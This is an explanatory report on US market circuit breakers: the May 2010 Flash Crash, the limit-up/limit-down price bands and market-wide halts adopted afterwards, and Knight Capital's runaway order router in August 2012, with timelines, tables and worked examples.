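The crash did not come close to triggering the market-wide halt. The Dow fell 9.16 percent and could have fallen twice as far without a halt because, as Donohue pointed out, only the 20 percent threshold applied that late in the day under the 1998 rule. The lowest threshold, 10 percent, applied only earlier in the day.

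The New York Stock Exchange had a stop for individual stocks, a "speed bump" that switched trading in a stock to a slow, manual mode. Between 2:30 and 3 p.m., about 1,000 stocks and other securities went into slow mode for more than a second. While a stock was in slow mode, other exchanges were free to ignore New York's price for it.

Procter & Gamble went into slow mode on the New York Stock Exchange at 2:45:52. Its shares kept falling on other exchanges and 83 seconds later reached $39.37, 36 percent below their price at 2:40. Accenture went into slow mode at 2:46:10 and traded at one cent on another exchange less than two minutes later. Donohue blamed these falls on orders that had left New York for less liquid exchanges. Others argued at the time that slow mode had attracted buyers and absorbed some of the selling.

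The cancelled trades give each side some support. Exchanges later cancelled 20,761 trades at extreme prices, none of which had taken place on the New York Stock Exchange, so slow mode evidently protected the people who traded there. Slow mode may well have hurt Accenture, but nearly 83 percent of the securities with cancelled trades did not trade on that exchange at all, so it cannot have directly caused their collapse.

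An exchange may also stop sending orders to a rival that repeatedly takes more than a second to respond, a step known as "self-help". Nasdaq declared self-help against NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange, at 2:37, and a smaller Nasdaq exchange did the same at 2:38. Arca denied having had problems serious enough to justify it. Brokers could still send orders straight to Arca, and the regulators were unsure that self-help had made much difference. It is understandable to suspect that it did, though, because Arca was the home exchange for 225 of the 326 securities with cancelled trades.

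Trading firms' own automatic pauses probably did the most harm. Many firms had written their programs to pause when prices moved beyond set limits, so that a person could look before trading resumed. At about 2:45, according to the summary MarketWatch printed, the programs of many firms that normally supplied buy and sell orders paused. Because so many paused at once, some order books ran out of buy orders.

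Sell orders kept arriving because falling prices triggered stop-loss orders, which the firms' pauses did not block. Brokerage firms that normally filled small investors' orders themselves also began sending most of them to the exchanges, where they competed for the few buyers left. The firms' pauses mainly removed buyers, whereas a pause by the exchange would have held back both buyers and sellers, as Stop Logic did in Chicago.

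In some order books, the only bids left were stub quotes of about a cent. Bids for Accenture fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds, then recovered within seconds. More than 7,400 of the cancelled trades were at five cents or less.

Exchange-traded funds, such as SPY, whose shares trade on an exchange all day, were hit hardest, and 227 of the 838 had cancelled trades. A Vanguard fund that holds almost the entire US stock market fell and recovered with the market until just before 2:55. Its bids then disappeared and it traded at 15 cents, although the E-mini had begun to recover ten minutes earlier and the shares the fund owned were already recovering.

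The breakdown was severe, but more than 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3 p.m. changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. Data from the exchanges also suggest that their ten largest suppliers of orders together supplied more as volume rose. That total can hide large differences between firms, and it does not include the prices at which they were willing to trade. Still, the evidence suggests that many firms withdrew from particular shares and some from the market altogether, while others continued trading.

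### How long people took

Trading firms' programs could stop themselves at once, but people had to decide when to restart them. Staff at the firms told the regulators what they had needed to judge:

- whether the prices were real or came from faulty data
- how much the firm had already gained or lost, and how close it was to its risk limits
- whether exchanges would cancel some of its trades
- whether its computers could handle the volume, which had risen nearly tenfold
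- whether a catastrophe had happened that they had not yet heard about

Some firms switched to manual trading and could handle only some of their usual shares. Most prices were normal again by about 3 p.m., so checking and returning to the market took up to 15 minutes. The five-second pause in Chicago gave programs enough time to adjust but was far too short for most of these checks.

Firms were particularly worried that exchanges would cancel trades. A firm might buy a collapsing share for $15 and sell it a minute later for $40. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm has sold a share it does not own and may have to buy one at the full price. A firm that fears this has good reason not to buy during a crash, when the market needs buyers.

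The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, decided which trades to cancel only after the market closed at 4 p.m. They cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3 p.m. at prices 60 percent or more away from the last price at or before 2:40. If that last price was $50, for example, they cancelled sales at $20 or less. Exchanges typically use a threshold of 10 to 20 percent when only one or a few stocks are involved. Many traders complained that they could not see how the exchanges had arrived at 60 percent.

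As the public looked for a culprit, one rumor held that a trader had typed "billion" instead of "million". In response to rumors of erroneous trades, CME Group said the same day that a Citigroup firm's trading in CME index futures did not appear irregular. Another theory blamed a huge order in Procter & Gamble shares, but their steep fall began only at 2:44, minutes after that of the market as a whole.

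On Monday 10 May, Schapiro met the heads of six exchanges and FINRA, and they agreed on an outline of the single-share pauses that followed. The SEC could not yet name a cause, and the number of securities with cancelled trades was also uncertain. Schapiro told Congress on 11 May that it was 286, and a week later the two agencies put it at 326.

| Human response | Date | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
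| Trading firms check their systems and return | 6 May 2010 | Up to about 15 minutes |
| Exchanges agree which trades to cancel | 6 May 2010 | More than an hour |
| Schapiro and exchange heads agree an outline of new halts | 10 May 2010 | 4 days |
| CFTC and SEC publish preliminary findings | 18 May 2010 | 12 days |
| CFTC and SEC complete their full report | 30 September 2010 | 21 weeks |
| Their advisory committee makes its recommendations | 18 February 2011 | More than 9 months |
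| Police arrest Navinder Sarao | 21 April 2015 | Almost 5 years |

The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* gives the dates of the three official reports. Schapiro and Gensler (2010) released the full report to the public one day later, on 1 October, in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*.

The Brady task force had explained the much larger crash of 1987 in less than twelve weeks. The investigators of 2010 had better computers and a shorter event to study, but far more records. Investors traded just over 600 million New York-listed shares on the main day of the 1987 study and 10.3 billion on 6 May 2010. Each exchange kept records in its own format and identified brokers rather than traders. Investigators had to ask the brokers who the traders were and then match the answers, because different brokers could list the same trader under different names.

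### Competing explanations

The full report attributes the crash to the combination of a market already short of buyers, a large sale by a program that ignored price, and the reaction of other trading programs. CME Group objected on the day the report came out. It said that the fund company's orders made up less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and that the company sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

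Those figures do not rule out the sell program as a cause of the crash. Total sales are a poor measure of selling pressure, because they include the same contracts passing repeatedly between high-frequency traders. A more useful comparison is between investors selling for good and those buying to keep. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and the buyers took only about 50,000. The program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. Without it, there would have been enough buyers for the remaining 45,000 or so, assuming that nobody else changed their plans.

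CME Group was right that the size of the sale alone cannot explain the crash. The same company had previously sold as much over a day without causing a crash, and on 6 May its program sold its last 40,000 contracts during the recovery. The sale was unusually fast, and it came when buy orders were already scarce.

High-frequency traders were also obvious suspects. In *The Flash Crash*, the later journal version of their paper, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared these firms' trading on 6 May with the three days before. They found that the relationship between price changes and what the firms bought and sold did not change when prices fell, although slower market makers did change their behavior. Together, the two kinds of firm never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

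The slides conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, which is reasonable if it means that they neither started it nor malfunctioned. But their normal strategy was to buy when the price was rising and sell when it was falling, over periods of a few seconds. This does little damage on a calm day, but on 6 May it added to the selling and to the trading volume that sped up the sell program.

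This study is not independent support for the regulators' account, because their full report drew on an early version of it and all four authors had worked at the CFTC as employees or contractors. Its advantage is that it uses every account's trades, which few researchers have seen for such an event.

In a 2016 study summarized by Kirilenko and colleagues, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen followed the sell program's own trades and argued instead that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down. If so, futures sellers lost access to buyers in the stock market, and the futures price had to fall further to attract buyers. This explanation fits the regulators' finding that arbitrageurs were unable or unwilling to buy enough in the final seconds. It fits less well with Donohue's evidence that the E-mini and SPY moved almost in tandem until the pause, although a second-by-second price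 chart could hide a break lasting milliseconds.

Menkveld and Yueshen also addressed a dispute about how aggressive the sell program had been. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never sent an order that would trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

On 21 April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested a new suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' home in west London. US authorities accused him of spoofing, or placing large orders he intended to cancel so that other traders would misjudge how many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

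Sarao's fake sell orders could have contributed to the crash, but at most they made a fragile market somewhat weaker. CFTC staff had found that from 2:30 p.m. the E-mini's order book held many more sell orders than buy orders, and spoofing creates the same appearance. Traders or programs that read the book could have held back from buying. But fake orders cannot explain the 80,000 contracts that investors sold, or why firms stopped buying individual shares after the E-mini had begun to recover.

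The case shows how little people had understood the crash. In June 2010, Donohue told regulators that the exchange had reviewed an hour of trading with more than 3 million messages and found no evidence of improper or illegal activity. After the arrest, CME Group (2015) repeated that both it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 2010 report, which begins its account with a sale of futures. No automatic stop in use on 6 May could have identified Sarao's orders as fake, because a fake order looks like any other until its owner cancels it.

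## Price bands and new market-wide halts, 2010 to 2013

The exchanges and the SEC introduced an automatic halt for single shares before they knew what had caused the Flash Crash. The halt was running by 11 June 2010, 36 days after the crash and 16 weeks before the regulators finished their full report. The rule was crude, and the exchanges needed most of the next three years to replace it with a better one.

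### The single-share halt of June 2010

On 10 June, the SEC (2010) approved a trial rule that would last until 10 December. If a share's price rose or fell by 10 percent or more within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. When the New York Stock Exchange switched to slow mode on 6 May, sellers had gone to other exchanges. The new rule prevented this by stopping trading in the share on all exchanges together.

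The rule covered only S&P 500 shares, and only from 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m., which left out the start and end of the trading day, when prices often swing most. The New York Stock Exchange began with five companies on Friday 11 June and expected to cover the rest by the following Wednesday, according to the Washington Examiner's *SEC puts in new ‘circuit breaker’ rules*. The rule did not yet cover exchange-traded funds, which were the worst affected on 6 May.

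The first halt came on Wednesday, 16 June, when three trades in Washington Post shares went through at about $919, twice the market price, according to the Daily Herald's *NYSE halts trading of Wash Post shares*. The exchange cancelled the trades as errors, and the shares closed up 37 cents.

More false trips followed. On 29 June, a trade of 8,820 Citigroup shares at $3.3174, 12.7 percent below the previous trade, halted trading in the stock of one of the country's largest banks, according to Finextra's *Circuit breaker called into action after Citi trade spooks market*. The trade was worth about $29,000, and the exchange later cancelled it. On 14 September, an order used up all the bids for the steelmaker Nucor on a small exchange, and 100 shares sold for a penny each. That $1 trade halted trading in the stock. Barr (2010), in *Nucor’s single stock flash crash (updated)*, reports that it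 reopened five minutes later in its earlier range of $39 to $40.

Moore (2010), in *Circuit breakers, yes. But how about the market breakers?*, credited the new rule with saving Citigroup from a much larger fall. That seems generous, because the low price came from one mistaken trade that had already happened when the halt began, and the share would probably have recovered without help. A pause can still be useful after such a trade, since it lets buyers return before stop-loss orders execute.

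After an order for shares of the oil company Anadarko traded at $100,000 a share and triggered a halt, the brokerage firm Themis Trading objected in *200 shares of APC at $100,000/shr triggers circuit breaker* that "One trade should not trigger a halt." The firm wanted exchanges to require a minimum number of trades before a halt and to check those trades against the current bid and ask. Otherwise, anyone able to make a single bad trade could halt a stock everywhere.

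The rule had this weakness for as long as it was in force. On 23 March 2012 Apple shares, which had opened at about $600, dropped to $542.80 in a burst of trades on the BATS exchange. After a five-minute halt they resumed trading at $597.58, according to Fortune (2012).

### Cancelled trades and placeholder quotes

Firms had been afraid to buy during the Flash Crash partly because they could not tell which trades the exchanges would cancel. On 10 September 2010 the SEC (2010) approved fixed thresholds for cancelling trades. It also approved extending the single-share halt to stocks in the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large companies, and to some exchange-traded funds.

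| Situation | Exchanges cancel trades at least this far away |
|---|---|
| Halted share priced at $25 or less | 10 percent from the price that triggers the halt |
| Halted share priced above $25 and up to $50 | 5 percent from that price |
| Halted share priced above $50 | 3 percent from that price |
| No halt, 5 to 20 shares affected | 10 percent from the last normal price |
| No halt, more than 20 shares affected | 30 percent from the last normal price |

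If a $40 share falls fast, a halt is due at $36, and exchanges cancel any trade at $34.20 or less. Buyers therefore know in advance that a purchase at $35 will stand and one at $20 will not. Exchanges cancel more trades under the new levels than they did under the 60 percent threshold of 6 May, so people who buy at absurd prices are not rewarded. But trading firms can write the new levels into their programs in advance.

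On 5 November 2010, the SEC barred market makers from using placeholder quotes, such as a bid of one cent, to meet their duty to quote. They now had to keep both a bid and an offer within a set percentage of the best prices in the market. The rule does more to prevent trades at absurd prices than to stop a fall. Market makers' bids can follow a falling market down because the limits move with the current best price, and many high-frequency traders are exempt.

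### How limit-up/limit-down works

On 5 April 2011, the exchanges and FINRA proposed replacing the single-share halt with limit-up/limit-down (LULD) price bands. The LULD Plan's website has the current rule.

Two central data processors, which combine the prices from all the exchanges, calculate a reference price for each share as the simple average of its trade prices over the preceding five minutes. To keep the bands from changing too often, the processors replace the reference price only when the new average differs from it by at least 1 percent, and they keep each reference price for at least 30 seconds. The first reference price of the day is usually the opening price on the exchange where the company is listed.

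The processors then set a band above and below the reference price. The band's width depends on the type of share and on the previous day's closing price.

| Previous closing price | S&P 500 and Russell 1000 shares, some exchange-traded funds | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75 percent, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75 percent, whichever is less |

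The bands double during the last 25 minutes of the trading day, except for shares in the right-hand column priced above $3. Funds that multiply an index's daily movement have wider bands, in proportion to that multiple.

For a large company with a reference price of $25, the band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. Suppose someone sends a market order to sell 2,000 of its shares when the cheapest other seller asks $25.02 and these bids are waiting:

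| Price offered | Shares wanted | Under the halt of 2010 | With the price band |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24.98 | 300 | 300 trade | 300 trade |
| $24.50 | 400 | 400 trade | 400 trade |
| $23.90 | 300 | 300 trade | 300 trade |
| $23.40 | 500 | 500 trade | None trade |
| $0.01 | 1,000 | 500 trade, then the share halts | None trade |

Under the older rule, the seller received $36,169, including $5 for the last 500 shares, which sold at one cent each. The halt began only after a trade had moved the price by at least 10 percent, so it could not prevent that trade. Exchanges would later cancel the one-cent sales, but until then neither the buyer nor the seller knew whether those sales would count.

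With the band, the first 1,000 shares sell for $24,464 and the order stops, because the next bid is below $23.75. Exchanges differ in what they do with the rest of a market order. Suppose this exchange turns the rest into an offer to sell 1,000 shares at $23.75, the lowest price allowed. The lowest offer in the market is now equal to the bottom of the band, which puts the share into a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. The processors stop moving the band, and trading can continue within it.

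If buyers take all 1,000 shares at $23.75 within those 15 seconds, or the seller cancels the rest, trading continues normally. If even 100 shares are still on offer at that price when the 15 seconds end, the exchange that lists the company declares a five-minute pause, which every other exchange must observe.

The listing exchange then reopens the share with a single-price auction, which can settle outside the old band. If the company has announced terrible results and the auction settles at $22, the new band runs from $20.90 to $23.10. A lasting fall therefore goes through after a delay, while a momentary shortage of bids should be over before the auction. Originally, other exchanges could restart trading after ten minutes even without an auction. Since November 2017 they have had to wait for it, a change that followed the repeated halts of August 2015.

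The trigger addresses Themis Trading's objection, because a mistaken trade at one cent or $100,000 cannot happen during ordinary trading hours and so cannot stop trading in the share. A pause begins when an offer or bid stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds and nobody takes it, which is better evidence of a shortage of buyers or sellers than one strange price. Fifteen seconds is enough time for trading programs to send new orders, but hardly enough for a person to do more than notice. Over 90 percent of these limit states end in less than five seconds, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019).

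If the seller in the example cancels the last 1,000 shares, the best bid is $23.40, which is too low to trade, and the cheapest offer is $25.02, inside the band. Anyone may still buy at $25.02, but nobody can sell to the waiting buyers. This is called a straddle state, and the design has no automatic pause for it. Officials at the listing exchange may order a pause if they think trading has become abnormal.

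A steady decline doesn't trigger a pause either. If a share loses 1 percent a minute and trades at regular intervals, its five-minute average is only about 2.5 percent above the current price. Even if the reference price is another 1 percent out of date, the share stays inside a 5 percent band, and after half an hour it has lost 26 percent without a pause. It would have to fall by roughly 2 percent a minute for several minutes to reach the edge of the band.

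### Market-wide halts at 7, 13 and 20 percent

On 31 May 2012, the SEC approved both limit-up/limit-down and a replacement for the market-wide rule that had failed to stop trading on 6 May 2010. *SEC Approves Proposals on Extraordinary Volatility in Stocks and Market*, a summary by the law firm Orrick, notes the two main changes to the market-wide rule: smaller falls would trigger a halt, and the halts would be shorter.

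The new rule uses the S&P 500, which covers far more of the market than the Dow. The exchanges calculate the thresholds each day from the previous close, rather than once a quarter.

Ehsan (2026), in *Nasdaq and NYSE Arca Are Set to Launch 23-Hour Stock Trading*, appears alongside a reading of 7,353.40 for the S&P 500. If that were the previous day's close, the thresholds would be:

| Fall from previous close | Index level | Reached before 3:25 p.m. | Reached at 3:25 p.m. or later |
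|---|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 6,838.66 | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13 percent | 6,397.46 | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20 percent | 5,882.72 | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day. If the market falls 7 percent, stops, recovers and falls 7 percent again, it keeps trading until the loss reaches 13 percent. The exception after 3:25 p.m. avoids halts that would force the exchanges to reopen in a hurry just before the 4 p.m. close. It also means the market could fall 19 percent in the last half-hour without a market-wide halt.

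If traders behave like the students in Ackert's laboratory markets, shorter halts should weaken the magnet effect. But a 7 percent threshold is easier to reach than a 10 percent one, so traders have to think about it more often. Nobody could use a real halt to test which effect was larger until March 2020.

The new rule would have halted trading on 6 May 2010, because the S&P 500 was down about 8.6 percent at its low, past the 7 percent threshold but short of the next one. Judging by the Dow, the index would have crossed 7 percent between 2:42 and 2:47 p.m., before Accenture traded at one cent. The halt would have lasted until about 3 p.m. and prevented most of the absurd trades. But price bands on single shares were the better remedy that afternoon, because a market-wide halt would have come after much of the fall in futures and closed the market just before prices rebounded on their own.

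### From crash to working rule

| Step | Date | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges file the single-share halt | Week of 17 May 2010 | Under 2 weeks |
| SEC approves it | 10 June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| It starts with five New York shares | 11 June 2010 | 36 days |
| It covers all S&P 500 shares | 16 June 2010 | 41 days |
| SEC extends it to the Russell 1000 and some funds, and approves fixed levels for cancelling trades | 10 September 2010 | 4 months |
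| SEC approves the ban on placeholder quotes | 5 November 2010 | 6 months |
| Exchanges file limit-up/limit-down | 5 April 2011 | 11 months |
| SEC extends the single-share halt to nearly all remaining shares | 23 June 2011 | 13 months |
| SEC approves limit-up/limit-down and the new market-wide halt | 31 May 2012 | Almost 25 months |
| Both start, with price bands for large companies only | 8 April 2013 | 35 months |
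| Price bands start for other shares | 5 August 2013 | 39 months |
| Price bands cover every share all day | 12 May 2014 | 4 years |
| Limit-up/limit-down becomes permanent | 11 April 2019 | Almost 9 years |
| The market-wide halt becomes permanent | March 2022 | Almost 12 years |

Regulators approved the first halt quickly because it required little of anyone and did not depend on a theory of what had gone wrong. In *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, Schapiro (2010) told the Senate that the exchanges had agreed on its outline at one meeting and that the public had ten days to comment. Calling it a trial also made it easier to approve a rule that everyone expected to change.

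Limit-up/limit-down took effect almost three years after the crash, and about two years after the exchanges had written a complete plan. According to the approval order, *Joint Industry Plans; Order Approving, on a Pilot Basis, the National Market* (2012), in the Federal Register, the SEC published the plan for comment in June 2011 and received 18 letters, from Vanguard, Deutsche Bank, CME Group and Knight Capital among others. It then extended its own deadline three times, from September 2011 to the end of May 2012. The exchanges were still amending the plan a week before the Commission approved it.

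The exchanges and processors then had to build the limit-up/limit-down system. They missed a planned start in February 2013, and in April the bands applied only from 9:45 a.m. and only to larger stocks. The system had been approved but was not yet running when Knight Capital lost control of its trading on 1 August 2012. The SEC had proposed a rule on pre-trade limits for brokers earlier, in January 2010, before the Flash Crash.

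The delay did less harm than one might expect from the dates, because the cruder halt stayed in place throughout. Other institutions could follow the same order by installing a simple halt within weeks, accepting some false triggers, and using the time to design one that responds to better evidence. This approach depends on false triggers doing little harm, as was the case when trading in Nucor stopped for five minutes.

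### The long trial and the rules in 2026

The SEC had approved limit-up/limit-down for a one-year trial, which it extended six times. During the trial, SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017) compared the price bands with the halt they had replaced, in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*. Large companies' shares had fewer pauses under the bands, but smaller companies' shares had more. Cancelled trades had not become rarer overall, although the bands were meant to prevent bad trades.

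The result on cancelled trades may be misleading because the data included trades cancelled for any reason, not just for a bad price. The early system also used a poor reference price for shares that opened without a trade, which caused needless pauses until the exchanges changed the method in 2016. In their own assessment, the exchanges found fewer cases in which a share had six or more cancelled trades in a day. In another study, SEC economists found that the bands reduced brief, extreme price swings, although the result depended on the method. Overall, the evidence favors bands over the older halt, but less strongly for small companies than for large ones.

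When the SEC made the rule permanent in 2019, it also approved narrower bands for the first 15 minutes of the day. Until then the bands had been twice as wide during that period, and some shares reached a limit at 9:45 a.m. only because the bands narrowed. The exchanges calculated that the change could quadruple the number of limit states in shares during those 15 minutes, but they expected traders to adjust their quotes. The SEC accepted the risk of more limit states in return for fewer bad trades.

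The LULD Operating Committee, the group of exchanges that runs the rule, counted 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in 2025 (*Annual Report for 2025*, 2026). About one limit state in nine led to a pause, and an average trading day had about 43 pauses. Very few involved large companies, with a group of about 1,000 large-company stocks having one pause in total every two or three days. The committee saw no need to change the bands. It is judging its own rule, but the figures do suggest that the 15-second wait keeps most brief gaps in the order book from causing a pause.

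ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported on Sunday 6 December 2026 that major US exchanges planned to begin overnight trading late that day, mostly for overseas investors. The newest change, approved in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), is a set of temporary price bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. that work quite differently from the daytime ones.

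The listing exchange sets an overnight band once, before trading starts, using the official closing price and a later price from the evening. The August order set the time for the evening price at 7:45 p.m., though the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a National Market System Plan* lists a later temporary amendment to a calculation time, which may be this one. The lower edge is 20 percent below the lower of the two prices and the upper edge is 20 percent above the higher, with wider minimum distances for low-priced shares. If the $25 share falls to $24 in the evening, its overnight band runs from $19.20 to $30, more than four times as wide as its daytime band.

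Trading does not pause automatically when a price reaches the edge of the overnight band. Officials at the listing exchange can halt trading in the share, for instance if orders keep arriving outside the band. The halt then lasts for the rest of the night, because the SEC expects more buyers and sellers in the next session. The overnight bands end at 4 a.m. so that prices can respond freely to company news, and no bands apply until the daytime ones begin at 9:30.

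## Knight Capital's 45 minutes without an automatic stop, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker and market maker in Jersey City, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its computers spent about 45 minutes buying and selling shares that neither the firm nor its customers wanted. The trades cost Knight $461.1 million, according to *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012).

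The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that settled its case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of the findings.

### How 212 orders became 4 million trades

The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router once had a function called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares as the small orders traded, and Power Peg stopped when the customer's order was complete.

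Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, so Power Peg would no longer stop automatically if it ran. Nobody tested the old function after the change.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that told the router which function to apply to an order. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody did. As a result, the flag switched on Power Peg instead of the new code on the eighth server.

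Suppose a customer wanted 500 shares and the router bought them 100 at a time. A working counter would stop it after five trades, but Power Peg had no count, so it kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customer's order was complete, but that information never reached the router. From 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. It averaged about 19,000 trades per customer order, roughly 100 shares per trade and almost 1,500 trades per second.

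Knight made four mistakes: it left the old code in place, moved the counter, reused the flag and failed to update one server. If it had avoided any one of them, the other three would probably have done no harm that morning.

Knight had a price check that kept an order's limit within 9.5 percent of the best price in the market, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including these 212. The check would have helped little anyway, because the problem was the number of orders. The Chicago exchange's checks had the same weakness in May 2010. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. In the example, such a control would have blocked the sixth order.

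### When people noticed, acted and understood

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2012 | Knight starts installing the new code |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | The first of 97 automatic e-mails reports an error |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and senior Knight staff see large positions building up |
| About 9:35 | The New York Stock Exchange calls Knight |
| 9:58 | Trading volume on the exchange peaks |
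| About 10:15 | The unintended orders end |
| 2 August | Knight announces a loss of about $440 million |
| 6 August | Investors rescue the firm |
| By 14 August | Press reports blame an old program |
| 16 October 2013 | The SEC publishes its explanation |

Eighty-nine minutes before the market opened, while the router was handling some orders meant for early trading, an internal system sent a group of Knight employees 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC thought that monitoring them could have prevented the whole event. That is probably right, though an employee reading them would also have had to know what Power Peg was, nine years after Knight stopped using it.

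When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account that included trades the system could not match to a customer's order. Several systems fed the account, so staff could not quickly tell which one was responsible. Their monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also did not show the limits, so staff had to remember them.

People at the exchange noticed almost as fast. That week, Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced reported in the New York Times that exchange officials and some Knight employees had sent alarmed messages to Knight managers in the first minutes of trading. Duncan Niederauer, the exchange's chief executive, said the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes". He had a reason to make the exchange look alert, but Knight employees gave the reporters a similar account.

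A Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), puts the call at about 9:35. The Journal's unnamed sources said that Knight's traders and supervisors struggled to find the fault, and that the exchange called several times before deciding to shut the firm off. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak report in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* that many people on the trading floor already knew whose orders they were.

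Knight had no procedure for such an incident. It left the problem mainly to its technology team, which looked for the cause while the router kept trading. Two people briefed on the matter told Bloomberg News that staff went through eight sets of software, which may be a loose description of the eight servers.

At some point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This caused more orders to set off Power Peg, because the old code was still on those servers and the customers' orders still carried the flag. Undoing a recent change is a natural first response when a system fails just after an update.

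The Times compared the exchange's volume that morning with its average over the previous seven trading days. Volume was 12 percent above average in the first minute, 116 percent above in the third, and about six times the average at 9:58. It then fell sharply and was close to normal by 10:15. The accounts disagree about who ended the trading. The Journal's sources said the exchange did, while the SEC mentioned only when Knight stopped sending orders.

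### The $2 million limit

Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. It built up these positions, about $6.65 billion in total, in 45 minutes, at an average of about $2.5 million a second.

The account that received the trades had a $2 million limit. If Knight had connected that limit to the router, the router would have stopped in about 0.8 seconds, assuming the positions grew at an even pace.

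Excess trading in the first minute was roughly a fiftieth of its later peak. Even at a fiftieth of the average pace, the account would have passed $2 million in about 41 seconds.

The estimates in the next table are based on an even pace of trading and losses in proportion to the positions. They probably overstate the early losses, because trading started slowly and a small position is cheaper to sell than a huge one.

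| If trading had stopped | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the $2 million limit, after 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $0.14 million |
| After one minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| At the exchange's call, after about 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| After 15 minutes | $2.2 billion | $154 million |
| After 45 minutes, as happened | $6.65 billion | $461 million |

Almost nine-tenths of the loss came after the exchange had called Knight. Its staff had noticed the problem in time to avoid most of the loss, but they did not stop the router.

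A $2 million limit might have been too tight for an account that several systems used and caused false trips on busy days. Knight could have set a $100 million limit instead, which would have stopped the router in about 41 seconds at the average pace.

Knight knew how to build an automatic stop. One of its trading groups had some strategies that shut down when their losses passed a limit, but the router had no such control.

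### The case for stopping first

Knight's staff tried to understand the fault before they stopped it, which was probably the wrong order. Knight's revenue in the previous quarter was $289.3 million, or about $4.6 million per trading day. Closing the entire firm for a day would have cost it about that much revenue, and the faulty trading lost the same amount every 27 seconds on average.

Closing would also have upset customers, a harm that revenue does not measure. But much of that harm occurred anyway. *Glitch causes big swings in some stocks* (Gogoi, 2012) reported that Knight told customers that morning to send their orders elsewhere.

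Another reason to stop first is that repairing a running system can make things worse, as it did when Knight removed the good code. If Knight had disconnected the router before changing the code, the same wrong guess would have wasted a few minutes of work. Knight could still have examined the faulty server and its records.

Fortune (2012) defended Knight's delay on the grounds that a market maker has to stay open for its customers, while other high-frequency traders can switch off as soon as they sense trouble. This explains why a market maker might hesitate over an odd price or a volatile morning. But it is a weak excuse for 45 minutes, because the duty to stay open has an exception for major errors, and the exchange had phoned Knight by 9:35.

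Choosing what to switch off is a harder problem. Knight's staff could see the positions but not which program was creating them, so a switch for each program would not have helped until they had found the right one. A switch for the whole firm would have required no diagnosis, but it would have cut off a tenth of US share trading instead of the 1 percent or so that normally went through the router. People facing that choice look for the narrower switch, which takes time. A limit on the router's own output avoids the choice because it acts where the fault is.

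Stopping first can also harm other people, as it did when many trading firms' programs paused together in May 2010. Knight's case was different because only one firm needed to stop and the rest of the market was calm, with the S&P 500 ending the day down 0.3 percent.

A stop also does not undo trades already made. Knight still had to get rid of its $6.65 billion of positions, and Goldman Sachs agreed to buy Knight's accumulated shares at a discount. According to Compliance Week, the loss was larger than the $365 million in cash Knight had reported at the end of June. On 6 August a group of investors invested $400 million in return for most of the company. Knight Capital Group (2012) acknowledged that without the money, the crisis would have threatened its ability to continue operating. Knight merged with a rival, Getco, the following July.

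### Why the market's halts barely helped

By August 2012, the single-share halt introduced after the Flash Crash covered nearly every US share. According to Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak, it paused only five of the 154 affected stocks: CoreLogic, China Cord Blood, Kronos Worldwide, Trinity Industries and Molycorp. A Bloomberg report reprinted by Financial Advisor put the number at six or more. By either count, about 96 percent of the affected stocks traded without a pause.

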